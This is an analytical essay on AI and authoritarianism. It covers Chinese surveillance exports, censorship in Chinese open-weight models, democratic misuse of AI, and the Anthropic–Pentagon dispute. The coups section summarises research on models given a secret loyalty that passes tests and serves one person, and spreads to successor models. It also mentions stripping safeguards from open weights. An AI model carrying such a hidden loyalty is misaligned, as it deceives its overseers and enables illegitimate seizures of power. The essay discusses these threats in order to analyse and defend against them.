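| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |
| Total | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, partly because they are richer, but they bought less of it from China. Compared with its exports of other technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Chinese foreign aid did not explain the difference, and neither did the bans that Microsoft, IBM and Google placed on some of their own sales, since the difference was already visible before the first ban in 2018, though it was smaller and less certain.

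The timing of the purchases suggests that autocracies and weak democracies wanted Chinese surveillance AI to deal with unrest. When unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it bought surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what else the economists controlled for. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest. Strong democracies did not react this way. Autocracies facing unrest also bought more Chinese weapons, but not more American surveillance AI or other Chinese technology. The 7-point estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the broad measure of unrest includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

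### Why the link with worse elections is not proof

The finding that best supports claim two is that elections deteriorated more in countries that had bought more surveillance AI from China in years of high unrest. For 46 autocracies and weak democracies, Beraja and colleagues compared election quality in the mid-2000s, before the export boom, with its level around 2019. Their index covers whether the opposition can run without harassment, whether the media are biased, whether the vote is peaceful and whether monitors attend. One standard deviation more imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 points, which is large because the index's standard deviation among these countries is about 0.6.

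The economists suggest that imports of Chinese cameras and the decline in election quality may be "joint outcomes" of a regime's move towards tighter control. They do not conclude that the cameras undermine elections. A president who decides to stay in power after a wave of protests may buy cameras, order weapons and jail the opposition leader in the same year. Elections then get worse whether or not the cameras work. The economists had nothing like the weather in their study of China to help them isolate the cameras' effect, such as a Chinese firm entering some countries and not others for reasons unrelated to politics.

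The comparison with American exports makes a specifically Chinese effect harder to believe. When autocracies and weak democracies bought surveillance AI from the United States in years of high unrest, their elections also deteriorated, by 0.67 points. This estimate is less certain than the one for Chinese exports. But if Chinese equipment spread a Chinese political model, we would not expect a similar decline after purchases of American equipment.

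The economists also found that only 1 of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter importers. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, almost one time in five.

The equipment can still do harm. A ruler who decides to crack down for his own reasons may succeed only because he has the cameras. Police AI reduced unrest in China, so it could plausibly do so elsewhere, though the study doesn't show how often that happens.

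### Whether the buyer matters more than the seller

Many of these results fit the objection to claim two that surveillance spreads because governments want it, rather than because China promotes its ideology. Buyers turn to China when they face unrest, and receiving Chinese aid makes no difference. Strong democracies that buy Chinese systems show no consistent decline in the quality of their elections. Other suppliers are also easy to find. In the table, China accounts for about a quarter of the deals with autocracies and weak democracies, and almost two-thirds come from countries other than China and the United States. Beraja and colleagues reproduce an American company's announcement of a deal in Kuwait, and their examples include German and Israeli sales.

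Demand is only part of the explanation, because governments facing unrest buy more from China but not from the United States. Chinese firms developed their products for police who wanted to prevent protests, so the products may suit other governments with the same aim. The Chinese government may also subsidise the sales, although the economists could not test this. If Chinese firms left the market, some buyers would probably pay more or get a system that suited them less.

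The evidence therefore supports a modest version of claim two, in which China makes it easier for governments that already want to repress their people to buy the tools. Supporting Eric Schmidt's version, in which fragile democracies see China succeed and are tempted to copy it, would require evidence that governments change their aims. The economists group weak democracies with autocracies, so their results do not show whether fragile democracies in particular are changing.

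### How censorship gets into Chinese models

A government has to buy a camera system, but anybody can download an open-weight model, often without thinking about politics. If the model repeats the CCP's positions, those positions could reach people whose governments have no interest in Chinese methods.

The censorship starts with Chinese law. AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they launch. By November 2025, it had registered 611 services and 306 apps. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, reports that developers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The lists are secret, but they probably include the names of leaders and terms such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. These rules add to the limits on training data and the 2,000-question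 test that Chinese developers already face.

Only some of the rules' effects remain when someone outside China downloads a model. Companies usually run keyword filters on their own servers to block questions or answers, so the download doesn't include them. But the choice of training data, and any training that rewards approved answers, change the model's parameters, which the user does download.

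In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several DeepSeek models and checked how often their answers matched misleading CCP talking points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched them 5 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

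Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with an expanded set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the CCP talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The gap between languages suggests that the censorship mainly affects Chinese speakers, including those who live abroad.

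Other tests produced much higher figures. When the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026, only 17 to 41 per cent of the answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, gave five Chinese models ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that, in English, the models repeated the claims or dodged the question 60 per cent of the time. The figures differ partly because CAISI counted agreement with particular talking points, while Aleph Alpha and NewsGuard also counted refusals and evasions as failures. Evasive answers withhold information, but they do less than false ones to spread a government's views.

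### Whether it survives retraining

Newer Chinese models vary more in how they answer political questions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions in five language versions. Some Chinese models criticised Beijing openly. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead.

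Chinese models gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Their answers were generally less favourable when Ozerov told them that they were working for a US company, and also tended to be less favourable when he ran them inside the software that developers use for coding agents. A foreign company that runs a Chinese model in English to write code will therefore see less of the censorship than a Chinese speaker who asks a chatbot about Tibet.

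Retraining can reduce a model's lean toward official Chinese positions but doesn't fully remove it. Ozerov tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that other developers had fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. Some of these versions endorsed official positions less often, but the original lean could still appear. The lean can also appear in ordinary work. In some tasks, models inserted official Chinese wording that implies Taiwan is part of China, which a busy user might not notice. OpenAI's newest image model did this too.

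That last result shows that Beijing's influence does not depend on Chinese companies. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that researchers found the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is probably because American developers also train on Chinese text from the internet, much of which comes from state media or has passed through censors. Ozerov cites similar work by Waight and colleagues, who found that models tend to favour a country with little press freedom when they answer in its language. Training a larger American model on the same text would not by itself solve this problem.

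### American companies that use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned of a repeat of what happened with Huawei. Small American phone carriers kept buying Huawei's cheap network equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

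Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes three companies that the committees studied. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot, which became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models.

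In the first half of 2025, the Chinese Qwen models were the basis for 39 per cent of the fine-tuned models that developers created on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. By September, Qwen had more total downloads than Llama, the model family of the American company Meta.

The chairmen attribute this adoption to the models' low price, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. They found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on the terms the market wants. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) likewise describes the Chinese models as cheaper and easier to customise than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither source suggests that companies choose the models because they like China's politics.

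The chairmen respond that a company that adopts a model also imports its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices." Ozerov's results partly support them, since some of the political lean remains after retraining. But Airbnb and Anysphere use the models for customer support and code, where political questions seldom come up. An odd phrase about Taiwan in a support message would be a real fault, but a much less serious one than spreading one-party rule.

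Their evidence of Chinese intent is stronger. The State Council has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of using cheap exports to make foreign users dependent. Whether this works depends on how easily users can switch to other models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded even if Beijing later restricts new versions. The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how hard it is to switch, because Huawei's customers had to send engineers up towers to replace its equipment. However, finding every product that contains a Chinese model may be harder than finding antennas.

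Distrust also limits the spread of Chinese models. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), an article from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million and that several governments have banned it. According to the article, consumers and companies overwhelmingly prefer American models, and censorship puts customers off. Qwen could still be widely used despite this preference, because companies that build on open weights don't have to tell their customers.

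*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and have the government test Chinese models systematically. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have disclosed Moonshot's model to Cursor's customers. Other proposals would punish illicit distillation and involve allies. Most of these measures are compatible with slowing the training of frontier models, because they concern which models companies use and what buyers know about them.

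### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification for something, such as how a camera system stores images of faces or how software names countries. Companies and governments often adopt a standard because others already have, so whoever writes it can influence products even in places where they have sold nothing.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, lists Taiwan as "Taiwan, Province of China" in its country codes, following United Nations usage, and software companies worldwide copy the list. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) names this standard as one possible reason for how AI models treat Taiwan, along with training data, censorship and propaganda, but does not isolate its effect. If the standard does matter, a Chinese position has reached American models through diplomacy that began long before chatbots existed.

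Chinese officials are now trying to shape the rules for AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe a diplomatic campaign that China's vice-minister of science and technology took to a United Nations meeting on May 5, 2026. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* connects such efforts to cooperation programmes through which Beijing wants to export AI products. The programmes also promote non-interference, the doctrine that states should not interfere in how other states treat their own citizens. Authoritarian governments have an obvious reason to welcome that doctrine, even if they get their software from elsewhere.

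Most of the evidence for this route concerns what the Chinese government wants. No data comparable to the surveillance trade data show whether countries changed how they govern after adopting a Chinese standard. Influence over standards also depends on votes, alliances and who attends the meetings, so the United States could lose it even while building the world's best models. Sending more engineers and diplomats to standards bodies would be a more direct response than training models faster.

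### What a faster American frontier would change

Faster progress in frontier American AI would probably do little to reduce the camera trade. The deals in the economists' dataset end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and mostly involve facial recognition that already worked well enough for the police who bought it. A better American language model doesn't make a Chinese camera system more expensive or less useful. Beraja and colleagues suggest trade rules modelled on those for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Such rules would have to cover many exporters, because if only Chinese equipment were banned, buyers could turn to plenty of other sellers.

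Chinese AI models have spread abroad even though the United States leads in ability. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) argues that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) says Beijing prefers models that are cheap, open and easy to export, because the country with the most powerful model may not be the one that dominates. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every mental task (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*).

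CAISI's download figures show that more capable models are not always more widely adopted. A month after its release, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent of the downloads that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from the American company OpenAI, had received in its own first month. Yet Kimi scored higher on seven of CAISI's eight tests. Size probably explains much of the gap, since Kimi is so large that few people own the hardware to run it, while gpt-oss is easier to use.

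Supporters of the rivalry argument still have a good reply. The chairmen list near-frontier performance among the attractions of Chinese models, so the gap in ability must matter to some customers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that leading open-weight models were already within four to seven months of the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If American companies stopped for a year while Chinese companies continued, the best model in the world might be Chinese, as well as cheap and open. Progress at the frontier also improves smaller models through distillation.

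But Chinese developers use distillation too. The chairmen found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, so faster American progress would also help Chinese companies. *Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes another source of progress. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the commission found that using AI throughout Chinese industry produces data that improves the models, even though China is short of compute.

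An American company could compete for these customers by releasing the weights of a model it already has, without training a more powerful one. That would be compatible with pacing, but it would create a safety risk. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, as Hedlin warns, and the company cannot recall the copies. He therefore wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, which would require research on safeguards that survive retraining.

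## How democracies use the same tools

Supporters of the rivalry argument expect a democracy to use AI better than China would. In 2024, Altman described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, assuming that the country that builds a system largely determines how people will use it. But British police use facial recognition on the street, and the American military wants to use language models for any lawful purpose. Whether an authoritarian lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI quickly therefore depends partly on how well democracies restrain their own governments and AI companies.

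### The checks on a democratic government

The most important checks on an unlawful programme are courts, which can stop it; voters, who can remove the politicians who ordered it; journalists, who can reveal it; and officials, who can refuse to carry it out.

AI most directly threatens officials' power to refuse orders, because obedient machines could replace them in a democracy as well as in a dictatorship. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later.

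Journalists and courts depend on officials too. Reporters often learn about a secret programme from someone who works on it, and people can't challenge surveillance in court until they find out that the government was watching them. If AI lets an agency run a programme with 5 analysts instead of 500, far fewer people can leak or testify. The agency can also use AI to search phone and email records for anyone who leaks.

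Elections are harder to undermine this way because thousands of local officials run them. But voters can punish only the abuses they hear about, and a governing party could use AI to watch its opponents or write propaganda tailored to each voter.

### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez looked for signs of these problems in six AI systems that governments already use. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea and its public justification through procurement, design, testing and launch to oversight and current use. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern.

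| System | Country | What it does | A weakness the researchers found | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates | Vague search logs that nobody can audit | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Wide discretion for police operators | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam | More false alarms for non-Dutch citizens | Scrapped by the city |
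| Lavender | Israel | Recommended military targets in Gaza | Human checks that lasted seconds | Reportedly out of use |
| IJOP | China | Flags people for detention in Xinjiang | Arbitrary signs of criminality | Still expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Recognises faces on the Moscow metro | A legal exemption for security agencies | Still expanding |

Several weaknesses appeared under different kinds of government. Operators relied too heavily on automated recommendations. Governments merged data from many sources and used systems built for ordinary administration to police people. Laws had gaps, users ignored existing rules, and some systems singled out or disadvantaged particular groups.

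Sfera, which Moscow introduced so that passengers could pay their fares with their faces, shows how a convenient service can become a police tool. By 2022, the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no new protest had begun. A Russian law limits how organisations handle biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services.

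Britain also has a legal gap, since it governs facial recognition through a patchwork of recommendations. Auditors from the University of Essex found that police operators had considerable freedom to decide which uses were proportionate. But Sania and her colleagues report no British arrests comparable to those in Moscow.

Lavender, which recommended targets to the Israeli army, had the deadliest consequences. The army says its analysts check every recommendation against international law and military directives. According to investigative reports, however, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man. About 10 per cent of the people the system listed were wrongly identified. An official with 20 seconds and almost no information can technically refuse to approve a target, but has little basis for doing so.

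The study has serious limits as evidence about democracies in general. Six cases cannot show how common these weaknesses are, and the researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English. They also define authoritarianism as a set of practices rather than a type of state. This is a reasonable way to study technology, but it makes some overlap with democracies almost certain, because most modern governments merge databases and leave gaps in their laws.

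The researchers also looked only for features that enable abuse, and left those that restrain it for later work. They can therefore show that democracies and autocracies share certain weaknesses, but not that these lead to equal harm. A welfare programme that a city abandoned after a trial is very different from a system that helps detain people en masse.

They also found that the harm in the other cases, as with IJOP, did not depend on highly capable AI. Slowing or speeding up frontier AI would do little about systems like these.

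### Number-plate cameras in the United States

The study's most detailed example from a democracy is Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras photograph passing cars. Its software reads the number plates, and police can later search the records. One camera reveals little about a driver, but records from many cameras can show where somebody has been, and Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Flock also connects its cameras to state and national databases, including the FBI's National Crime Information Center. Some of the national databases are often wrong or out of date, which increases the risk that police will harass an innocent driver.

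Businesses, homeowners' associations and individuals buy many of the cameras in this network and own the data they collect. These owners receive no legal or ethical training and generally face weaker oversight than the police. Informal sharing between these owners and the police gives federal agencies a way around state laws that restrict the use of number-plate data.

Flock requires police to record a reason for each search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague to audit. The company cannot detect when a user abuses the system. In 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a police officer in Texas had searched number-plate cameras nationwide, including in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion.

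No central authority runs the network, which makes it difficult to dismantle. A city council can cancel its own contract, but the cameras owned by local businesses and neighbouring towns will stay up. Sania and her colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to such fragmented systems because people usually picture authoritarian technology as something a central government controls.

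The American press exposed these problems, partly by publishing emails between local police and immigration officers, but the institutions that should act on its findings mostly have not done so. Flock raised $275 million in 2025 and continues to expand.

### How a small group could seize power

Flock's cameras threaten civil liberties gradually, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a sudden threat to democracy. The report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Heads of government, military commanders and executives of leading AI companies would be best placed to try.

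A coup, like repression, has always needed the cooperation of many people, and the report describes three ways AI could remove that need.

1. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
2. Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they pass normal tests but serve that person when it matters. If the army and the civil service adopt the models, the loyalty spreads through the state. Models that help to develop their successors could also pass it on.
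3. A group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons, while everyone else had to rely on weaker systems.

Nobody has used AI to seize a country, and plotters would need a system that reliably obeyed them while deceiving everyone else. Doubts about whether dictators can rely on AI to obey them apply equally to American plotters.

AI could also make refusal more reliable. Davidson and his coauthors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and auditors to check models for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. A model that consistently refused unlawful orders might be a stronger check than an official, because a president could not threaten it.

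The coup argument complicates the case for a large American lead. If a few people control AI far ahead of all other systems, the lead that protects the United States from China also gives those people exclusive access to dangerous abilities. A secretive national programme to beat China would increase the danger by reducing outside scrutiny. Pacing AI development would allow more time to develop audits and rules for sharing access. But the same argument applies to a Chinese lead, and the CCP would start with fewer checks on its power.

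Sania and her colleagues focus on current systems. They cite the coup report when they urge policymakers not to treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as dependent on future frontier models. Both groups can be right, because Sania's group describes harm already happening and the coup report describes a possible takeover. But only the takeover becomes more likely as frontier AI improves, so it matters more to the debate about slowing AI development.

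In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei named the CCP as the actor most likely to use AI for tyranny, but he also warned about democratic governments and AI companies. He admitted that the warning about AI companies was awkward for the head of one to give. These companies control large data centres and the most capable models, and some could influence the many millions of people who use their products every day.

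Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He called for a ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and for strict limits on fully autonomous weapons. However, he did not want democracies to slow down at that point, because he thought authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

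Anthropic was already arguing with the American government about two of these limits. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions on its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

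Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each of the company's refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle. American law already lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of anybody's life "automatically and at massive scale". A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would therefore give Americans little protection until the law changed.

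He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, on the grounds that current AI is too unreliable to control them. He accepted that they might one day be critical for national defence, and offered to help the department make them more reliable.

Pentagon officials replied that the military does not conduct domestic surveillance and that humans are involved in all lethal decisions, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities*. They also insisted that private companies could not dictate how the military uses its tools. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed a legal brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses.

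A serious democratic argument supports the department's position. Americans elected the president, who commands the military. If every supplier could set its own limits on lawful operations, power over the armed forces would pass from elected leaders to unelected executives such as Amodei, who has himself described this danger.

But if the department already forbade both uses, Anthropic's restrictions would have barely limited it in practice. The 20-second checks on Lavender's targets also suggest that having a human in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

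Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries, and he might also use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since Hegseth would be labeling Anthropic a danger to national security while treating Claude as essential to it.

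Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. A single company's refusal is a weak check on a government that can turn to the company's competitors.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had labelled it a risk under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. The government's written case was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Lin also noted that the official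 who wrote the memo was still negotiating with Amodei after Hegseth had signed the designation, writing on March 4, "I think we are very close here." She struck down that designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The federal appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the government, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict.

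On September 25, the same court upheld the designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the claim that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

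Neomi Rao, another judge in the majority, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. On Rao's reasoning, the department could exclude almost any AI company it no longer trusted.

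The ruling also conflicts with the proposed defences against a coup. Davidson and his coauthors want military AI to refuse unlawful orders, whereas Katsas treated a constrained model as a danger to military operations. Soldiers could die if a model refuses too readily, but a model that never refuses removes a check on unlawful orders that human soldiers have provided.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider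 bans. The lawsuits concern whether the government could punish Anthropic for its refusal. They will not settle whether it may use AI to analyse data it buys about Americans, which Congress could decide by changing the law.

### Whether open societies correct their mistakes

Supporters of the rivalry argument can accept all of this and still prefer an American lead. They can argue that every government is tempted to abuse AI, but open societies expose and correct abuses more often. This is a difference of degree, but it could matter greatly.

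The Anthropic dispute is good evidence for this reply. Anthropic publicly refused a government demand, sued the government and won in one of two courts. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. So did 149 former judges and a group of former military leaders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Chinese AI companies have no comparable way to resist their government.

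SlimmeCheck is a clearer example of correction, because the city of Amsterdam stopped the programme itself. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or had a non-Western nationality. Outside evaluators took part in the testing, and the city disclosed the results of its trial, in which SlimmeCheck performed worse than the existing process. The poor results made it easier for officials to abandon the system without embarrassment.

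SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. It came from a democracy, but the American and British systems are still expanding despite criticism. Lavender may be out of use, partly because of international pressure. Four systems from democracies and two from autocracies are too few to estimate how much more often democracies correct abuses.

An older American case shows how slow correction can be. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of the programme in 2013 and fled to Russia. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress voted to end it the following month. The press, the courts and elected politicians all helped end the programme, but doing so took more than a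 decade and required a leak.

Even slow correction can make a large difference over time. Suppose that an abusive programme has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year in a democracy and a 1 per cent chance in an autocracy. After 20 years, about 12 per cent of such programmes would still be running in the democracy, compared with 82 per cent in the autocracy. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how two governments that start the same programmes could end up with very different societies.

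The calculation assumes that the rates stay the same, but AI could change them. If an agency needs fewer people to run a programme, fewer people can expose it, and the democracy's rate could fall from 10 per cent towards the autocracy's 1 per cent. A successful coup could bring it close to zero. Supporters who rely on this reply therefore have a strong reason to protect courts, journalists and officials who refuse orders, even where that slows AI adoption.

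Democratic checks also mainly protect a country's own citizens. Anthropic objected to the mass surveillance of Americans, but its policy for the military already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. Most of the people in Gaza whom Lavender could select as targets could not vote in Israeli elections. The rivalry argument is about who shapes the future of the whole world, but most people in the world cannot vote in American elections, and American courts give them little protection from American surveillance.

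## Weighing an authoritarian lead against loss of control

Most people live in neither China nor the United States, and a Chinese lead in AI would matter to them mainly because of what China could do beyond its borders. Their governments can refuse to buy Chinese cameras or chatbots, but would have much less choice if AI enabled China to defeat their armed forces, dictate their policies or make its rule permanent. The third claim of the rivalry argument is that this danger outweighs the risks of developing AI quickly, the worst of which is loss of control.

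### From a lead in AI to military dominance

Amodei fears both outcomes. In the September 2026 essay that called for a slowdown, he also warned that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI. Even if they avoided that, he wrote, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and complains that it leaves out the steps in between. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long.

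Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that powerful AI would be like a new country of ten million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners in any field. They would speed up the economy and scientific research, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. A country with such a workforce might conquer others or threaten them until they obeyed. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, calls the latter "compellence". As an example of what a technological edge can do, the article cites the Gulf War of 1991, when American guided weapons and computing power overwhelmed the Iraqi army.

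China would face opponents far stronger than Iraq. Its better models would have to yield better weapons, cyber-attacks or battle plans, and its factories would have to produce the equipment in large numbers before other countries caught up. It would also need a way to counter American nuclear weapons, which could destroy Chinese cities however many battles China's drones had won. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years. The Americans could not dictate terms, partly because they had few bombs and did not want another war.

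Bauschard stresses that drones need minerals, factories, engineers and military units as well as software. A ranking of AI models is therefore a poor measure of military power, but that doesn't make a Chinese lead in models less worrying. China already makes most of the world's small drones. If America's better models currently make up for China's larger factories, losing the lead in models would leave the United States behind in both models and manufacturing.

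A short lead could matter most in cyber-attacks, because they need no factories. In an interview for Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra put American models six to nine months ahead and said that a lead of that size "really matters" for cyber capabilities. A government that could switch off another country's electricity could make demands without sending soldiers. But this power would last only until the victim repaired the flaws the attack had exploited, so it would be more useful for a sudden demand over Taiwan than for controlling the world.

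A state that represses its own people also does not necessarily attack others. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several. People who fear a Chinese lead can answer that how a government behaves while other armies constrain it is a poor guide to how it would behave if they no longer could. The same doubt applies to any country that gained such an advantage, though the CCP faces fewer checks at home than an American president does.

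### How dictatorships have ended, and what AI could change

Even a very powerful dictatorship is less frightening if it will probably fall within a few decades. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian states, an extreme kind of authoritarian state that demands complete obedience from everybody, have been so short-lived. In excerpts posted on the blog Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years before its military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Such regimes are hardly a threat to the long-term future if they are bound to be brief, but later dictators could learn from their mistakes if they were brief by accident.

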